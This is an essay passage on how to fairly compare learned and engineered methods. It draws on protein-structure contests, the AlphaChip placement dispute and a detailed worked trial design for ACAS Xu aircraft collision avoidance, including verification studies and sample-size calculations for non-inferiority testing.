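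CASP also shows that whether learned or traditional methods do better can depend on the amount of data. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych et al., 2025) reports on the 2024 round. Deep learning dominated at predicting protein shapes, where it had a huge archive of known structures. It was also substantially better than traditional methods at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, though on fairly easy targets. For RNA, with far fewer known structures, it did no better than traditional methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known.

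Many fields of machine learning use a permanent version of such a contest. David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) describes this *common task framework*, in which everyone has the same training data and scoring rule, and a referee holds the test data. This makes methods easy to compare, but teams that can submit repeatedly to the same hidden test gradually learn what scores well on it.

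Contests can also mislead if the most important competitor doesn't enter or the scoring rule favours one approach. Markov describes a 2023 macro-placement contest with 140 practice designs and 198 hidden ones, in which the top six teams reported using conventional optimisation without machine learning. Google didn't enter, so we can learn little about AlphaChip from the result. The contest also penalised slow programs, which would have lowered the score of a method that trains for hours on each design.

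Teams also have very different amounts of computing power and human help, so a contest often compares their resources rather than their methods. New answers to test against may also be scarce. CASP depends on laboratories solving structures at the right time, and a round may include only a few dozen targets of a given kind. For aircraft near-collisions, organisers would need a simulator that both sides accept.

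### Protocols that rivals write together

When the two sides disagree about what would be a fair test, they can design one together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this *adversarial collaboration*. Before anyone collects data, both sides agree on the methods, the problems and the scoring. Each side writes down what it expects and which results would count against its position. People with no stake in the outcome run the test, and everyone commits to publishing the results.

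The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested two theories of consciousness in this way, using brain recordings from 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither theory's supporters abandoned it. An agreed protocol can therefore establish what happened even if neither side concedes. Zhang's work with Biegert on one shared set of weather forecasts had some of the same benefits.

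A joint protocol for chip placement could keep Google's designs private. Google could host the test on its own computers, and an outside referee could choose the blocks at random from a complete list. Google's engineers would set up AlphaChip, Cheng and colleagues would set up annealing, and the vendors would set up their own programs and waive the licence terms that prevent publication. The sides would agree in advance on time and hardware limits, and on whether AlphaChip could train on earlier versions of a block. Engineers could then rank the finished layouts blind, as they did in 2020, and the referee would publish the rankings and measurements but not the designs.

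The referee would need the complete list of blocks, since otherwise Google could offer only those on which AlphaChip does well. Annealing's supporters would also need a few practice blocks, because AlphaChip's developers have had years of experience with Google's designs.

### What to release

Both sides of a comparison should release the same material. If confidentiality prevents this, a referee should at least be able to inspect the material. Most of the items below would have settled a specific question about chip placement.

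| Material | Question it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The test problems, or a way for outsiders to run other methods on them | Does AlphaChip beat annealing on Google's own blocks? |
| Complete code for both methods and the scoring program, with version numbers | Was the annealing baseline in the *Nature* paper too weak? |
| Trained weights, and the training data or a measure of its similarity to the test problems | Did AlphaChip practise on earlier versions of the test blocks? |
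| Every finished output | Which of ChiPFormer's two scores is right? |
| Results of all runs, including failures, with their random seeds | How often does training fail, and how much does timing vary by chance? |
| Hardware, running time, pre-training, tuning trials and hours of human work | What did a "six-hour" layout cost in total? |
| The test plan, dated before the first run, with later changes marked | Did anyone choose the designs or the score after seeing results? |
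| Financial interests, and any licence that restricts publication | Who could have gained from the result, and which comparisons are missing? |

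## A complete trial, worked through for aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good subject for a full trial because correctness is critical, data is scarce, and developers have already built rule-based, optimised and learned versions of the same system.

### From written rules to optimised tables

Large airliners have long carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains its main steps. TCAS assumes that both aircraft will keep their current speed and direction, and calculates when and how closely they will pass. If they will pass too closely too soon, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react, and picks whichever gives more vertical separation. It then recommends the gentlest manoeuvre in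 that direction that achieves the required separation. Many other rules cover poor sensor data and changes of plan.

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts collision risk about 8-fold when one aircraft carries it and 62-fold when both do and their pilots obey it. But it gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and its rules interact so much that engineers struggle to predict the effect of changing one.

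ACAS X, its successor, uses a table of numbers instead. Its developers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, then assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to alerts and reversals. An algorithm called dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of collision, calculating the expected penalty for each manoeuvre in every situation on a grid. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. The table is an engineered method because its contents follow from a model and penalties that the developers wrote down.

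TCAS and ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, have already been compared in something close to a full trial. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) simulated both systems on the same encounters, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. When pilots obeyed, ACAS Xa improved safety by 16% to 24%, and it issued about 60% fewer instructions to manoeuvre. TCAS did better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system, but ACAS Xa's loss there was about a tenth of its overall gain. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS Xa was approved for European airspace in March 2025 and is now replacing TCAS on airliners.

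### Networks that copy the tables

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn. Its table for turns originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, and still exceeded 2 gigabytes after developers removed most of the grid points. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted a replacement under 120 megabytes that would fit on older flight computers. They trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table's scores, then split it into 45 small networks that ran as fast as the table.

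Julian and colleagues compared the final networks with the table on 10 million simulated encounters, counting *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If every encounter counted equally, the networks had about 1,451 and the table 1,472, a difference that chance could easily explain. The first set of small networks had been 25% worse than the table. They used simulation results to improve the training and reported results for every version on the same set of encounters, so a fair trial would need new encounters.

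These networks learned from 120 million grid points, all calculated by an engineered method. Their success shows that a network can compress a known answer, but gives little evidence of how well one would learn from scarce data.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) have since found another way to save memory. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, they turned each table into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. The five flowcharts take about 12 megabytes in total and give exactly the same advice as the tables at every grid point. On every processor tested, they ran faster on average than the networks. However, they store only the final advice, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs to deal with several intruders at once.

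Boniol and colleagues also checked five of the publicly available networks against the tables. The networks matched at least 92% of the table entries that required no action, but only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% on turns for a different, larger network. Some mismatches are harmless, since a gentle left turn may avoid a collision as well as a sharp one. A trial should therefore count near-collisions rather than mismatches.

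### What proofs and searches found

Researchers then tried to prove that the networks behave correctly. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing which case applies to each unit reduces the network to linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids trying them all. It solves the linear equations while temporarily allowing some units to have values that violate the rule, corrects those values one by one, and considers both cases for a unit only when corrections keep failing.

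The researchers tested ten properties, such as that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Six held on every network tested, though four of these concerned only one network each. A seventh held on 41 of 45 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on the eighth property, and it found counterexamples to the last two. They judged one of these failures acceptable, but the other was a real disagreement with the table. The program used rounded arithmetic, which slightly weakens the guarantee.

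Verification has become faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes these networks and allows 116 seconds for each of 186 questions, some of which originally took days to answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on how often a network violates a property, which is more useful for comparing methods than a yes or no on whether it ever does.

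All these properties concern a single piece of advice, but two aircraft can still collide after a series of individually reasonable turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore started from near-collisions and worked backwards to see whether an aircraft following the networks' advice could have got there. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice instantly and the intruder flew straight. Even so, they usually found an unsafe case within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network's advice turned it back.

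Random testing would probably have missed some of these cases. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, random simulations averaged 0.07 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million, so about 93% of such batches would contain none.

Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their result doesn't show that the table is safer. Boniol and colleagues found that the tables themselves break some of the ten properties. For instance, two of the five tables break a rule that the aircraft should turn sharply right when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Either the tables are faulty or the rule is wrong. A trial that graded systems by this rule could penalise a network for copying the table faithfully.

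### Stating the claim and registering the plan

Suppose a company claims that a controller trained on 20,000 recorded encounters is no worse than the ACAS Xu table at preventing near mid-air collisions between a drone and one other aircraft, using only turns and the same flight computer. The claim specifies the competing method, the amount of data, the kind of failure and the hardware, so a trial can prove it wrong. The 20,000 is illustrative, as are the trial's other figures unless a source is named.

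Both teams and a neutral referee would write the plan together, then *register* it before anyone generates a test encounter. Registration means depositing a dated copy in a public archive where nobody can edit it unnoticed. The teams can still change the plan, but readers will see what they changed and whether they had results when they changed it. Without registration, a team could drop a type of encounter its system handles badly, or switch to a more flattering measure of failure, without readers knowing.

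The plan also needs a rule for mixed results. EUROCONTROL used criteria from 2015 as a guide, but still had to judge afterwards how much the poorer result at middle altitudes mattered. Its judgement seems reasonable, but would have been more convincing if the criteria had specified in advance how large a loss in one altitude band was tolerable.

### Choosing the contenders

| Contender | Entry |
|---|---|
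| Engineered method (the baseline) | The ACAS Xu table for turns, in Boniol and colleagues' exact compressed form |
| Learned model acting directly | A network trained on recorded and simulated encounters, without the table's scores |
| Learned model with a checker | The same network, plus a program that predicts the result of each turn and uses the table's advice if the network's looks unsafe |
| Engineered method written by a model | New avoidance rules or a new table, written by AI coding agents |
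| Network copy of the table | A network like Julian and colleagues', reported separately because an engineered method supplied its training data |

TCAS would be too weak a baseline. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) reports that learned policies for small drones had 71% and 43% fewer near mid-air collisions than rule-based ones in two simulated settings. But ACAS Xa, which uses an optimised table, also outperformed the rule-based TCAS, so beating written rules doesn't show that a learned method would beat an optimised table.

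Another possible entry is a *safety net*, which combines a network with a list of its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two for simplified versions of ACAS X. The one for turns takes under 5 megabytes and matches the table at every grid point. It can't be safer than the table at those points, so it is another way to save memory.

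Katz, Moss and colleagues warn that controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning are often brittle and need careful tuning. Some of these researchers helped develop ACAS X, so they know the problem well but aren't neutral. Letting the network act directly would test their warning.

### Setting budgets, data sizes and encounters

Every system gets 120 megabytes of memory on the same flight computer and must give advice once a second. Each team gets the same hours for tuning and the same practice encounters. The break-even computing time hardly matters here, because the tables and networks both answer well within the second allowed.

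The learned method trains on six amounts of data, doubling from 1,250 recorded encounters to 40,000, with ten samples of each size. The engineers refit their model of aircraft behaviour to the same samples and recalculate the table. Only the result at 20,000 encounters decides the claim, and the other sizes show roughly where the two methods' curves cross.

Both teams can generate as many simulated encounters as they like, but the simulator must be fitted to the same recorded encounters. Otherwise the simulator would bring in a lot of outside data. EUROCONTROL's encounter model, for example, drew on more than 12 million flight hours of radar records.

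The test uses five families of encounter:

- ordinary encounters from a more recent year
- an intruder that turns or changes speed
- a slow drone and a fast intruder, the combination behind many of Bak and Tran's unsafe cases
- missing or badly delayed sensor readings
- a new type of aircraft, such as an air taxi that can hover

An outside group writes the last two families after the teams hand in their final systems, and the training data contains nothing like those families. Air taxis are a realistic test of scarce data. Katz, Moss and colleagues say engineers may have to rely on expert knowledge when they lack records of a new aircraft type. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes the networks' operating conditions in terms of their inputs, such as distance and angle. The referee could use such a description to look for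 input combinations with too few test encounters.

The main measure of failure is a near mid-air collision. Some encounters should end safely if the drone does nothing, so that the trial also catches systems that cause collisions. The plan should also limit unnecessary alerts, because a controller could avoid many collisions by turning away from every aircraft it detects. Finally, attackers with equal computing budgets search every system for unsafe cases, using methods like Bak and Tran's.

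### Deciding how much worse is still acceptable

No finite test can show that two methods are exactly equally safe, because some uncertainty about the difference always remains. The plan therefore sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall at which the learned method still counts as no worse. Suppose the margin is 0.1 percentage points. If the table fails on 2% of the test encounters, the trial has to show that the learned method fails on less than 2.1%.

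Regulators should choose the margin, because developers benefit from a generous one. The choice depends on the new method's other advantages, such as easier updates or lower cost. If it has none, there is no reason to accept any shortfall, and the trial should have to show that it is better. The baseline must also stay fixed. If ten successive replacements were each 0.1 percentage points worse than the system they replaced, all ten could count as "no worse" while the failure rate rose from 2% to 3%.

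This kind of trial is easier to pass if it is carelessly designed. If half the encounters are so easy that no system fails on them, the measured difference between two systems is half what it would be on the other encounters alone, and so more likely to fall within the margin. To check the trial, the referee can secretly enter a damaged version of the table that is known to be worse by more than the margin. If that version passes, the trial can't detect the differences it was designed to find.

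### Calculating the number of encounters

Every system faces identical encounters, with the same starting positions and the same sensor errors. Encounters on which both systems succeed or both fail don't affect the difference between their failure rates. The uncertainty therefore depends on *d*, the share of encounters on which exactly one of the two fails. If *m* is the margin, the number of encounters needed is

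*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*².

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a method whose true shortfall equals the margin. The 0.842 gives a method that is exactly as good as the baseline an 80% chance of passing. With *d* at 1% and *m* at 0.1 percentage points,

*n* ≈ 6.185 × 0.01 / 0.001² ≈ 62,000.

If each system fails on 2% of encounters, testing them on separate sets of encounters would take about 242,000 per system, nearly four times as many.

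| Share on which exactly one system fails (*d*) | Margin (*m*), percentage points | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 62,000 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 247,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 6.2 million |
| 1% | 0.001 | 618 million |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 6.2 million |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of encounters the trial needs. Very reliable systems need smaller margins, but they also disagree less often, which partly offsets the increase.

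The formula assumes a large sample of independent encounters, two methods that truly fail equally often, and a good estimate of *d*. If the learned method is truly worse by half the margin, the trial needs four times as many encounters for the same chance of passing. If the referee makes 20 variations of each recorded encounter and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 2.9 times as many. A small pilot study can estimate *d*, as long as the trial doesn't reuse its encounters.

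The same reasoning applies to Julian and colleagues' results. They didn't report how often exactly one system failed, but that rate can't have been higher than the sum of the two failure rates, about 2.9 in 10,000 encounters. Even in that worst case, their final networks were at most about 5% worse than the table, at the confidence level used here. If a 10% margin had been fixed in advance and the encounters had been fresh, such a result would have counted as "no worse". It would still have provided little evidence about the rare cases that Bak and Tran found.

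The company's claim covers all five families, so the learned method should have to pass in each. If an equally good method had an 80% chance of passing in each family, it would have only a 33% chance of passing in all five. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 113,000 encounters per family, or 563,000 in total.

### Reading the results

For each family, the referee subtracts the table's failure rate from the learned method's and calculates a 90% confidence interval. The learned method is no worse if the whole interval lies below the margin, and better if it lies entirely below zero. These invented results are for a single family of 62,000 encounters with a margin of 0.1 points.

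| Only the learned method failed | Only the table failed | Difference, percentage points (90% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 370 | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.13) | Learned method better |
| 315 | 305 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.08) | No worse, but not shown to be better |
| 335 | 285 | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) | Undecided: the learned method is probably worse, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| 755 | 745 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.12) | Undecided: the systems disagreed more often than expected, so the trial was too small |
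| 400 | 220 | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.36) | Learned method worse by more than the margin |

The plan must include "undecided" as an official verdict, or each side will claim an undecided result as a win. It can allow one extension with more encounters, provided it sets stricter limits to account for analyzing the results twice. In a larger trial, a method could be measurably worse than the table and still pass, because the whole interval could lie between zero and the margin.

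The results for the whole trial also need verdicts agreed in advance.

| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The network acting directly passes in all five families | The claim holds for these kinds of encounter |
| It passes in the three families the teams knew about, but not in the two new ones | The claim fails, though the network may be suitable where encounters resemble its training data |
| It passes only when trained on 40,000 encounters | The claim fails, because the network needs more data than the company said |
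| Only the version with a checker passes | The combination works, but the network isn't safe enough alone |
| Only the network copy of the table passes | A network can store the answer, but this one didn't learn it from the data |
| The network passes, but attackers find collisions that the table avoids | No approval until someone estimates how often those situations arise |
| The damaged table passes | The trial is invalid |

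### Replication, cost and remaining objections

A team with no stake in either method then tests the same final systems with its own simulator and new encounters. EUROCONTROL did part of this by having two outside organisations examine samples of its encounters with independent simulators. But one of them, Lincoln Laboratory, had spent decades working on TCAS, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), and a replicating team should have no such history. The team should also use more encounters than the first trial, because an equally good method with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 64% chance of passing both.

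The computing would be fairly cheap. Bak and Tran ran 300 million random simulations for one part of their study. Julian and colleagues trained all 45 small networks in a day on four graphics processors. At that rate, 60 training runs and 120 tuning trials (20 for each of the six data sizes), each covering all 45 networks, would take about 17,000 processor-hours, or roughly $70,000 at $4 an hour. Salaries for 20 people at $200,000 each would cost $4 million for a year, and flight tests would add to that.

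A trial like this would answer complaints about weak baselines, unequal tuning and test problems that one side had already seen. Supporters of engineered methods could still rightly object that the simulator may leave out whatever causes the next real collision, and experience in service could take decades to reveal the omission. Katz, Moss and colleagues put the current rate for passenger and cargo jets at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year. These supporters could also point out that an unchecked network would still have no proof of safety, and that attackers may have missed something.

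Supporters of learning could object that the simulator favours the table if both assume that aircraft move in the same way. A replicating team could partly answer this by building its simulator from different assumptions. Supporters could also say that next year's network will be better. That may be true, and they could enter it in a new trial under the same plan with fresh encounters.

Their best objection is that collision avoidance suits tables unusually well, because seven numbers describe the whole situation. A grid with 20 values for each of seven variables has 1.3 billion points, which a computer can work through. With 14 variables, the grid would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ points, and a single camera image contains millions of numbers. A win for the table would therefore be strong evidence about collision avoidance but very weak evidence about driving a car by camera.
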